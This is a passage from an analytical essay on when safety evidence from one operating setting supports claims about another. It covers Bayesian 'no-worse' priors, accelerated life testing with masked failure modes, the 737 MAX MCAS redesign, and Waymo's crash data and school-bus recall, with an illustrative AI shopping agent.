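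Littlewood and colleagues also found that someone who is certain the new system is no worse can still underestimate its failure rate. They might use the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one, thinking this can only be pessimistic. The resulting estimate is pessimistic before any testing but optimistic afterwards. In one example, the old system's expected failure rate is 0.1%. After 10,000 clean tests of the new system, using the old system's prior gives an expected rate of 0.0083%, while the true worst case is 0.0138%. In that worst case, wherever the old system would have had a very high failure rate, the new one has a moderate rate that still matters but is low enough to survive the tests.

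*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applied the no-worse belief to a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The target was 95% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, about one death per 92 million miles. If the company starts out 90% sure that its car is a hundred times safer than that, it can reach the target in the first city with 69 million miles without a death. If it is certain that the second city is no worse, it doesn't need any further miles there. If it is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80% sure, 170 million.

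The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the first city needed from scratch, because the company began with a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city but has only the 80% belief linking the two cities to go on in the second.

### A winter record for a summer claim

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, let the assessor hold a belief about the car's safety in both settings. Their car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer, and a demand is one traffic scenario. The assessor states that:

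- the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with probability 0.8;
- the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with probability 0.8;
- the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate, with probability 0.9.

The claim to support is that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper reports a worst-case confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. The paper estimates that those 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

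They leave out the proof, and the confidence figures are too high for the beliefs as stated. Here is a prior that satisfies all three:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | zero | just over 1 in 1,000 |

Updating this prior on 200 clean summer scenarios gives a confidence of 0.827, and adding the 1,000 winter ones raises it to 0.847. The beliefs allow this prior, so the worst-case confidence can't be higher than these figures. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives a formula by which this prior is the worst case. The exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios changes less than the confidence figures do. On the 2021 formula, the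 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones, and on either calculation they are worth no more than a sixth of their number.

Confidence in the summer claim doesn't level off under these beliefs either. The first clean winter scenario rules out the second row of the table. Each further clean scenario counts strongly against the third row and weakly against the first, but not at all against the fourth, in which the car is perfect in winter and inadequate in summer. With no summer driving, confidence peaks at about 0.835 after some 2,200 clean winter scenarios. After about 5,600 it is back below the assessor's initial 0.80, and after 50,000 it is under 0.05.

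Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, had already traced this effect to the wording of the no-worse belief. "Summer is probably no worse than winter" is compatible with "if the car is superb in winter, it must be worse in summer". They proposed a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement: whatever the old failure rate really is, the new one is no higher with probability φ. More clean running in the old setting then never lowers confidence in the new one, and in the limit the worst-case confidence is

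$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n}+(1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n}},$$

where n is the number of clean demands in the new setting, ε is the 1 in 10,000 of the assessor's first beliefs and p is the 1 in 1,000 of the claim. With no summer scenarios, this is simply φ. An assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no worse can get to 90% confidence on winter evidence and no further. With 200 clean summer scenarios the limit is 91.5%. So the levelling-off near 0.90 is roughly right for the stronger belief, which the 2026 paper doesn't state.

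### Is a harder test an unconditional improvement?

The stronger belief is appropriate when a system gains an independent safety monitor. Barring design mistakes, anything that makes the system fail with the monitor would also have made it fail without it, however good or bad the original system was.

Salako and colleagues put stress testing in the same category, on two conditions. Within each type of demand, the test cases must have the same distribution as real ones, and the test must contain more of the types that are known to make this system fail. The real failure rate is then no higher than the test rate, by the same reasoning as the dominance theorem. They allow for doubt about both conditions, since faulty test software could break the first and a wrong idea of what is stressful could break the second. They also describe a weaker case, where testers know only that such demands have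 troubled earlier systems. That supports a claim about what to expect on average, but this system may be an exception. The shop's developer is in the weaker position because their idea of a difficult request comes from experience with other agents.

When a developer is unsure what the system finds hard, a flawless record on hard tests can also be evidence that the tests target the wrong weaknesses. Suppose the developer is 90% sure it has Agent A, which fails mostly on hostile requests, and otherwise has Agent B, which fails mostly on routine ones. Its belief that deployment is no worse than testing is then 90%. Agent B is more likely to pass the hostile test, so this no-worse belief falls to 85% after 5,000 clean tests, 55% after 20,000 and 6% after 50,000. Unconditional improvement requires it to stay at 90%. The example is crude, since a real agent might be better than either, but the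 decline doesn't depend on a contrived worst case.

### Where the 0.9 comes from

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify their no-worse belief with weather and traffic data. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility in heavy traffic, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If each kind of scenario has the same failure rate in both seasons, then

$$q_{\text{winter}} - q_{\text{summer}} = 0.05\,(q_{\text{adverse}} - q_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

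Summer is no worse exactly when the car fails at least as often in adverse scenarios as in ordinary ones, which is monotone failure with two levels of difficulty. The drop in exposure from 14% to 9% doesn't affect whether this holds, and a drop to 13.9% would support the no-worse belief equally well. The 0.9 confidence in that belief has to come from knowledge of the car. It may fail mostly in the rain, but the exposure figures can't show that.

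The summer failure rate could be anywhere from 64% of the winter rate, if every failure happens in adverse scenarios, to 106%, if every failure happens in ordinary ones. The largest profile ratio is therefore 0.91/0.86, or 1.06. By Bishop and Povyakalo's method, 1,000 clean winter scenarios then count as about 945 summer ones, without assuming anything about difficulty.

That is a long way from 120 or 160. The two methods define confidence differently, but most of the gap comes from their different assumptions. The profile ratio assumes that ordinary summer driving is like ordinary winter driving, which an assessor might well doubt, given low sun or more cyclists. The no-worse belief allows for such surprises but ignores the information that the two seasons are mostly alike. If the assessor trusts the two categories, 945 is the better figure, but an assessor who doesn't trust them has no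 obvious source for the 0.9 either.

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had expressed a no-worse belief as a number. They suggest estimating the number from history, for instance from how often bug fixes have made programs worse. For a change of setting, the equivalent would be a record of how often systems have failed more after being moved to supposedly milder conditions.

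### Conservative about what?

The most pessimistic prior differs from one claim to another, so an assessor can't find it once and reuse it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the evidence and the statistical model. The detail in the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. If its log records failures without showing which were missed hazards and which were false alarms, an assessor who tries to use the log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

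It may be easier to change the safety claim than to defend the belief that easier means safer. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate the chance of getting through a limited amount of further operation without a failure, rather than trying to bound the failure rate for all time. Each period without a failure then justifies a longer one. Under the 2025 formula, for example, if an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no relevant fault, and the system has handled n demands without a failure, it has at least a 97% chance of handling n more, whatever n is. If the assessor is only 50% sure, that minimum falls to 83%.

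The shop could use this after a hard test that it doesn't fully trust. It would release the agent to a few real customers and widen the release as the clean record grew. The early evidence would then come from the right setting, but those customers would be exposed to whatever the test had missed. The shop would also have a reason to expand slowly because, as Bishop and colleagues note, an expanding fleet uses up its permitted amount of operation in fewer months than a fleet of constant size.

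### What "proven in use" requires

Safety engineers' rules for reusing a good record are stricter than either calculation. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the usual case, in which a plant's operators want to use an instrument that they know well but that nobody has assessed under IEC 61508. The standard permits this only if the instrument is "proven in use". Omron, which makes industrial controls, explains in its guide *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* that the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them. If they differ in any way, the claim also needs analysis and testing.

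EEMUA's *Prior use*, from an association of engineering equipment users, explains that a related rule, "prior use", calls for data from very similar applications. On a literal reading of either rule, a milder setting is a mismatch, just as a harsher one is. Other regimes accept a comparison. Littlewood and colleagues cite the American process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and a French railway rule that a change must leave the system at least as safe as before.

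Salako and colleagues read IEC 61508 as demanding an identical system in identical conditions, and think this requirement wastes good evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, defend the strict reading on statistical grounds. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If the supplier's records don't contain that combination but the new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

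The profile ratio would have caught this only if somebody had listed that input as a kind of demand. It would then be an untested kind, adding its whole share to the bound. Even that bound could be too low if the software stays in maintenance mode afterwards, because one bad input would then spoil the demands that follow it. In another of their examples, a developer assured the assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS, but the program soon stopped working properly after they switched on a GPS jammer. This problem is harder to anticipate because no list of request types would have included the presence of a satellite signal.

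Their other conditions would be awkward for the shop. The program's output must depend only on its input, and the program must start each demand from a known state. An agent that remembers earlier messages doesn't meet the second condition if each message counts as a demand. For software that is reset at intervals, Ladkin and Littlewood allow everything between two resets to be treated as one input. For the shop, a demand would then be a whole conversation, with the agent's memory wiped afterwards. The developer would have far fewer tests, and hardly any would match a future conversation exactly.

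The rules are being revised, but the 2010 edition applies until the new one is published. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a standards catalogue entry, lists a voting deadline of 13 November 2026 and new wording, explanations and examples for the annex on "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

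## How have milder conditions broken machines that passed harsher tests?

The "proven in use" rules require a long record under similar conditions, which no new product has. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose makers may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Manufacturers have dealt with this problem for decades by accelerated testing, in which they run the product hotter, faster or at a higher voltage than customers would, then calculate from the results how long it will last in ordinary use.

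The shop's developer claimed only that the agent would fail no more often with ordinary customers. An accelerated test is meant to support a stronger claim about how much longer a product will last in milder conditions, so its estimate can be badly wrong even when those conditions are safer.

### How heat stands in for time

Many products wear out through chemical reactions, which run faster when they are hot. Svante Arrhenius found a formula for this in the late 1800s. At absolute temperature T, the reaction rate is

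$$R(T) = \gamma\, e^{-E_a/(kT)},$$

where γ is a constant for the material, k is Boltzmann's constant and E_a is the activation energy, the minimum energy the reaction needs. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in use gives the acceleration factor, which is the number of hours of use that one hour of testing replaces:

$$AF = \exp\left[E_a\left(\frac{11{,}605}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{11{,}605}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right],$$

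with temperatures in kelvin and E_a in electronvolts (eV).

Escobar and Meeker apply this to an electrical part held together with adhesive, designed for use at 50 °C and tested at 120 °C. The two fractions are 35.912 and 29.518, which differ by 6.394. With an activation energy of 0.5 eV, the factor is e^3.197, or 24.5, so 1,000 hours in the oven represent about 2.8 years of use. But in their example, the activation energy is known from past experience only to be between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The factor could therefore be anywhere from 12.9 to 46.4, and the 1,000 hours could represent anywhere from 1.5 to 5.3 years of use.

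The formula assumes that the same reaction ruins the part at both temperatures. Parts often degrade through several reactions, each with its own activation energy, and engineers hope that one slow step controls the whole process. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that is usually impossible to verify completely.

### Failures that a harsh test hides

Suppose, as an invented example, that the part can fail in two ways:

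| | Activation energy | Life at 120 °C | Acceleration factor | Life at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhesive breaks down | 0.6 eV | 1,000 hours | 46.4 | 46,400 hours |
| Seal leaks | 0.2 eV | 3,000 hours | 3.6 | 10,800 hours |

In the oven, the adhesive fails after 1,000 hours, before any seal leaks. The engineers see only adhesive failures, so they apply the correct factor for adhesive and predict a life of 5.3 years, but the seals in customers' parts leak after 15 months. Reliability engineers call the leak a masked failure mode because the stress of the test hid it.

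The part still lasts more than ten times as long at 50 °C as at 120 °C, so it would have been correct to claim only that it does no worse in milder conditions. But the prediction of 5.3 years was too long by a factor of four. Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that such predictions from harsh tests to more moderate use raise serious concerns.

Lead-acid batteries provide a real case. *Long duration duty cycle requirements* describes a North American standard, IEEE 535:2006, under which 20 days at 63 °C count as one year at 25 °C. That is an acceleration factor of about 18, so 400 days of testing stand for 20 years. The standard's reasoning is that standby batteries mostly fail because the positive grid, the metal frame of the positive plate, corrodes. But *Accelerated life testing does it satisfy VRLA user and designer needs*, a paper on valve-regulated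 lead-acid batteries, reports that high-temperature tests missed a failure that occurs at room temperature. Users in the field were the first to discover this failure, which was in the negative plates. Heat had not brought out everything that could go wrong at room temperature, although, as with the leaking seal, this doesn't show that cool batteries died sooner than hot ones.

A harsh test can also be wrong about which conditions cause more failures, most easily when testers speed up use instead of raising the temperature. In another of Escobar and Meeker's examples, a washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. At 112 loads a week, testers can reach that median in ten months, provided that the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace. If the machine also had a rubber seal that perished after eight years regardless of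 use, the seal would fail at home after about 3,300 loads. In the test, the bearing would wear out at 5,000 loads with the seal almost new. The gentler use would then have the higher failure rate per load, which violates the condition of monotone failure.

The seal is a made-up example, but the effect is real. Escobar and Meeker note that some products deteriorate while standing idle, and that certain copier components last for more cycles when the machine prints faster. A later list of pitfalls, co-written by Meeker, includes ignoring idle time in tests that speed up use. Speeding up use can also make a product look worse than it is. For example, a toaster that never cools between slices may fail after fewer slices than one in a kitchen.

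Agent B's carelessness with routine requests was also a masked failure mode, because the shop's test was mostly hostile.

### Little evidence where customers are

Engineers who trust a harsh test often collect little evidence under mild conditions. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic device meant to operate at 10 °C, for which the makers wanted to know the failure rate over 10,000 and 30,000 hours:

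| Test temperature | Units tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

This is a sensible way to learn about the effects of heat, and failures rose steadily with temperature. But only 30 of the 165 units were tested at 10 °C, the temperature customers would use. None of them failed, which implies with 95% confidence only that fewer than 9.5% of units would fail within the length of the test. Any tighter claim about 10 °C depends on the curve fitted to the hotter units. Escobar and Meeker caution that accelerated tests typically give no useful sign of whether the model is wrong near the conditions of use.

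*Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) recounts how General Electric relied on an accelerated test of a new refrigerator compressor in the 1980s. The company stopped the test after a year without failures and had more than a million compressors in service by 1987. The first one failed after a year and a half, and virtually all of them would eventually have failed early. Replacing them cost more than $450 million. The test may have been too short, or it may not have accelerated whatever wore the compressors out. In either case, a year without failures under stress corresponded to fewer years of reliable use in a kitchen than the company had assumed.

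### The Boeing 737 MAX

Another problem, seen in the Boeing 737 MAX, is that engineers may redesign a machine to suit the new conditions. The MAX was an updated 737 with new engines and a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS responded to a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

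After the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In a covering letter, the panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that Boeing had designed the software for high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot keeps tightening a turn. Boeing then modified it to counter a tendency to pitch up at low speeds. Hart said this changed the software from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system".

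The force on a tail surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed, the same movement produces about a quarter of the force. A function that has to work in slow flight must therefore move the tail further to produce the same force.

AirInsight, a trade publication, dates the redesign to 2016. Bellamy (2019) reports the panel's finding that MCAS used a table of stored values whose high-speed entries came from Boeing's 767 tanker. The low-speed entries went in during flight tests of the MAX, so Boeing was still changing what MCAS did at a late stage. The panel found that much of the safety assessment did not keep up:

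| Part of the assessment | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Certification documents | Out of date in specific areas after MCAS changed |
| System safety assessment and functional hazard assessment | Not consistently up to date |
| Design assumptions | No adequate review, update or validation |
| Possible effects on the flight deck | No evaluation |
| Effects of the changes on crew workload | Not identified |

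"Not consistently" allows for some updating, and the panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the FAA's rule for modified aircraft. Under that rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts and anything they affect are safe, but need not reassess the rest. The panel found that the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their combined effects. MCAS also inherited data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without enough checking that they still applied.

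The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the description Boeing submitted lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how strongly it could push the nose down.

It is debatable whether slow flight was the milder condition. A high-speed windup turn is a violent manoeuvre that airline passengers rarely experience, while every flight begins and ends slowly. But a slow aircraft is often near the ground, with little height to recover. The panel's findings hold either way, because the mistake was to rely on an assessment of a weaker version of the function. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested an agent that had to confirm every refund, then dropped the confirmation step because its real customers were mostly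 honest.

### What else went wrong in the two crashes

MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how false readings triggered it more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. A mechanic had fitted the faulty, refurbished sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. On that aircraft's previous flight, MCAS had also pushed the nose down, but an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

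There were also failures in training and oversight. During certification, information about MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for crews, so the FAA's training specialists could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately correct heavy forces on the controls, but the accident crews did not respond as it expected.

In its review, the FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent to which MCAS could move the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The low-speed extension bears most directly on the last. The crashes are evidence that a safety assessment can become outdated when engineers adapt a design to new conditions. They don't prove that slow flight was dangerous for a machine that fast flight had shown to be safe, because a low-speed MCAS that compared two sensors might never have harmed anyone.

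### When engineers trust accelerated tests

Despite this, engineers continue to use accelerated testing. They argue that it works when they know how a product fails and check that it fails the same way under stress. Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that the test must produce the failure mode that occurs in the field. If there are several modes, engineers need to account for how each responds to heat, since a single acceleration factor can't cover them all.

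One precaution is to limit the stress. In *Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (2024), the engineers had 300 hours to test 200 units. More heat would have saved time, but they capped the temperature at 250 °C to avoid an unexpected change in how the units failed. Escobar and Meeker quote a rule of thumb from the engineer Ralph Evans, who considered acceleration factors of about 10 reasonable and thought much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". The battery standard's factor of 18 and most of the range for the adhesive part are above that.

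Engineers also examine what failed. When light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were tested at several temperatures and currents, a new kind of failure appeared at the harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamps. The first attempts to include the results from that combination gave physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, so the analysts left those results out. In a related analysis, a more elaborate model predicted that the LEDs would die sooner in normal use than in the test. Escobar and Meeker dismiss that prediction as nonsensical. They can rule it out because they know a good deal about how heat and current age an LED. It would have been wrong to dismiss the same prediction about Agent B on the grounds that ordinary customers must be easier.

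The best evidence for the engineers' position comes from the round lead-acid cells that AT&T installed in the 1970s, though accounts of them conflict. *Performance and lifetime comparisons of the round cell rectangular flooded cells* covers more than 14,000 cells over 24 years. At most 19 had fallen below 80% of their capacity, the industry's definition of failure. Accelerated tests had accurately predicted the corrosion and growth of the positive grid in a limited number of cells removed after up to 23 years of service. Yet Meeker lists the same design among the "reliability disasters". According to Meeker, an accelerated test had predicted a life of 70 years, but problems began in 1978, and a large proportion of the hundreds of thousands installed needed replacing.

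Both accounts may be true, since the 14,000 cells were a small part of the total and an accurate forecast of grid corrosion does not rule out other kinds of failure. The favourable account supports accelerated testing only for the one process that the engineers had studied and later checked in old cells. The engineers claim no more than that in their reply.

Engineers use some harsh tests to find a product's weak points, not to predict how it will perform in normal use. They shake and heat the product until it breaks, then fix what failed. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky, at the least, to predict normal performance from such a test, because designers change the product in response to what they find. They also mention a costly effort to remove a fault that would never have occurred outside the test. AI developers use adversarial prompts in much the same way, to find failures and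 then retrain the model. The success of accelerated life tests is therefore little reason to treat the results of adversarial testing as forecasts of ordinary use.

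## What happened when self-driving cars moved to roads thought easier?

Self-driving taxis resemble the shop's agent more closely than a heated adhesive does. The same software drives in one city and then in another, and much of the difficulty comes from other people's behavior. Some companies also argued openly that a car that could handle hard streets would handle easier ones.

### The hardest places first

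Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, made this argument in 2017. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told journalists that "the complexity is exponentially harder" on the city's streets, GovTech reported. Cars there had to pull into oncoming traffic to get past double-parked vehicles, deal with emergency vehicles and find their way through construction zones. According to a blog post by Vogt, quoted in Business Insider's *GM is testing its autonomous cars* (2017), Cruise's cars met challenging situations up to 46 times more often than self-driving cars in other test areas, with the largest gap for emergency vehicles.

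This argument is mostly about learning quickly. If a kind of problem turns up 46 times as often in San Francisco as elsewhere, engineers see as many examples of it in 1,000 miles there as in 46,000 miles elsewhere. Musa and Ackerman's testing compression works the same way, and the reasoning is largely sound.

*How Waymo handles autonomous driving in SF* (Crowe, 2021) reports the view of Cruise's Vogt that starting in the hardest places would let the company scale faster than starting in easier ones. GM said it had developed the car in San Francisco so that it could drive safely even in the most unpredictable circumstances. Inferring safety in easier places from performance in San Francisco requires monotone failure. It also requires considering the situations that are more common in the suburbs, because these set the largest profile ratio, and a count of what San Francisco has more of would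 miss them.

Cruise, GM's self-driving unit, could also cite its difficult streets to explain why it compared poorly with its rival Waymo. In the year to November 2017, human test drivers had to take over 0.8 times per 1,000 miles in GM's cars and 0.18 times in Waymo's, according to Claims Journal (2018). A year earlier, GM's rate had been about 18 per 1,000 miles. The gap between the companies didn't show which had the better car, because they tested on different roads.

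Cruise never collected much evidence for its claim. It reported that nearly all of its first million driverless miles were in San Francisco, a city with 19,000 people per square mile. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before they had a comparable record anywhere easier to drive.

### Waymo's record from city to city

Waymo went in the other direction, starting in what Crowe calls friendly driving environments in the suburbs of Phoenix and then moving to San Francisco. It didn't rely on its Phoenix record in San Francisco. Waymo (2022) describes more than 2.7 million miles of autonomous driving in the city with specialists at the wheel, who could take over when they saw fit.

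Driverless rides for the public started in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin on a small scale in 2024, and Atlanta in 2025. In August 2026 Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston and was preparing to go driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with employees as the first passengers. The company expects its safety process to "yield similar safety impact results" in new areas. This claim about transfer is more modest than Cruise's because it doesn't depend on the new areas being easier.

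Waymo publishes crash rates for five of these areas. The table covers driverless miles up to June 2026 and counts every crash in which someone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark is for city streets. The 95% intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by the published rates, which are 58 in Los Angeles but only 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta.

| | Million miles | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
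|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |

This is good evidence for transfer. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes in 29.7 million miles, or 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.68 in the three older areas. There is no sign that the cars became more dangerous outside the places where the company developed them, but with only 18 crashes, the true rate in the new cities could still be about 40% higher than in the older areas.

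Rates for single cities can mislead because they rest on few crashes. In Waymo's figures, Austin's rate fell from 0.70 to 0.52 in three months, but both rates imply 11 crashes, so the whole improvement came from one quarter in which nobody was hurt. Neither Austin nor Atlanta has had a crash with a serious injury. At the human rate, Austin would have had about 3.6 and Atlanta 1.9. The chance of seeing none would then be about 3% in Austin and 15% in Atlanta, so Atlanta's zero is very weak evidence so far.

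Outside researchers broadly agree with Waymo about injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its paper *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's injury crash rate 81% below the human rate, close to the company's own figure of 82%. The rate for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower, but this varied widely by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company gave them its mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that found a similar pattern in insurance claims. Over 25.3 million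 miles in four cities, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

It is harder to say whether any of these moves was to somewhere easier. By human crash rates, Austin is about half as dangerous as San Francisco, and Atlanta is about the same. But Waymo's crash rates hardly follow the human ones. People have 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, while Waymo has slightly fewer. That small difference may be chance, but the data clearly rule out Waymo having 2.7 times as many in San Francisco. Timing may explain some of the mismatch, since the software kept changing and the mix of old and new miles differs between cities. Even so, a low human crash rate in a new city looks like a poor reason to expect fewer crashes from Waymo.

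### Why the benchmark has to move with the car

Human crash rates vary widely within a city as well as between cities. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 downtown. If 80% of all driving is in the suburbs, the city average is 2.8. A robotaxi goes where its passengers want, so 70% of its miles might be downtown. People driving that same mix would have a rate of 4.8. A robotaxi with a rate of 3 would look slightly worse than the city average, although it would have 38% fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving the same mix.

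Waymo makes this correction by weighting the human crash rate in each area by the miles its cars drive there. It also adjusts for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32% of crashes with injuries. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the comparison can't support claims about places with snowy winters, such as Denver.

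The adjusted benchmark is the right one for deciding whether robotaxis are safer than people, but the percentages in the last column of the table are a poor measure of how well safety transfers. Waymo's cars crash about equally often in Atlanta and Los Angeles, but the percentage is much better in Atlanta (87% against 65%) because people crash more often there. If Waymo moved from Los Angeles to a city where people crash twice as often, its crash rate could rise by half and its percentage would still improve.

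### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

The best-documented problem after the expansion doesn't appear in the crash rates, because the cars hit nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front and down its far side, near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

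The news led Austin's school district to review footage from its buses. It found 20 illegal passings since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students get on and off the bus, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company would comply. Waymo refused. It believed that an update on 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

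Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

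On that account, the cause was a change Waymo made to its software, as Boeing had changed MCAS, rather than the move to new cities, and a car in Phoenix could have made the same mistake. But Austin's first cases came in August, and the release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, so something else was wrong too unless a few cars with early copies were responsible. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the cars in November 2026 because most of the violations had come after Waymo said the fix was complete. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) gives the company's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March.

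More driving alone does not explain the 12 citations well. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. The citations fell within seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles. At that rate, the first 100 million miles should have produced about 85. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, and some may have gone unseen, since Austin found its cases by searching its own video. But it is hard to believe that dozens of incidents went unnoticed.

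Waymo publishes its miles and crashes but not how often its cars met a stopped school bus in each city, so outsiders can't calculate the profile ratio. The ratio may well have been high in Atlanta, where Waymo had opened only in June and had its first school term that autumn.

Few people would have rated these scenes as hard. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall, on a clear, dry morning. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a prompt asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly and the supervision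 failed, so no test of the driving software alone, however hard, would have revealed the problem.

Problems near schools also occurred outside the new cities. Eleven days later, a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, in the Los Angeles area, and NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

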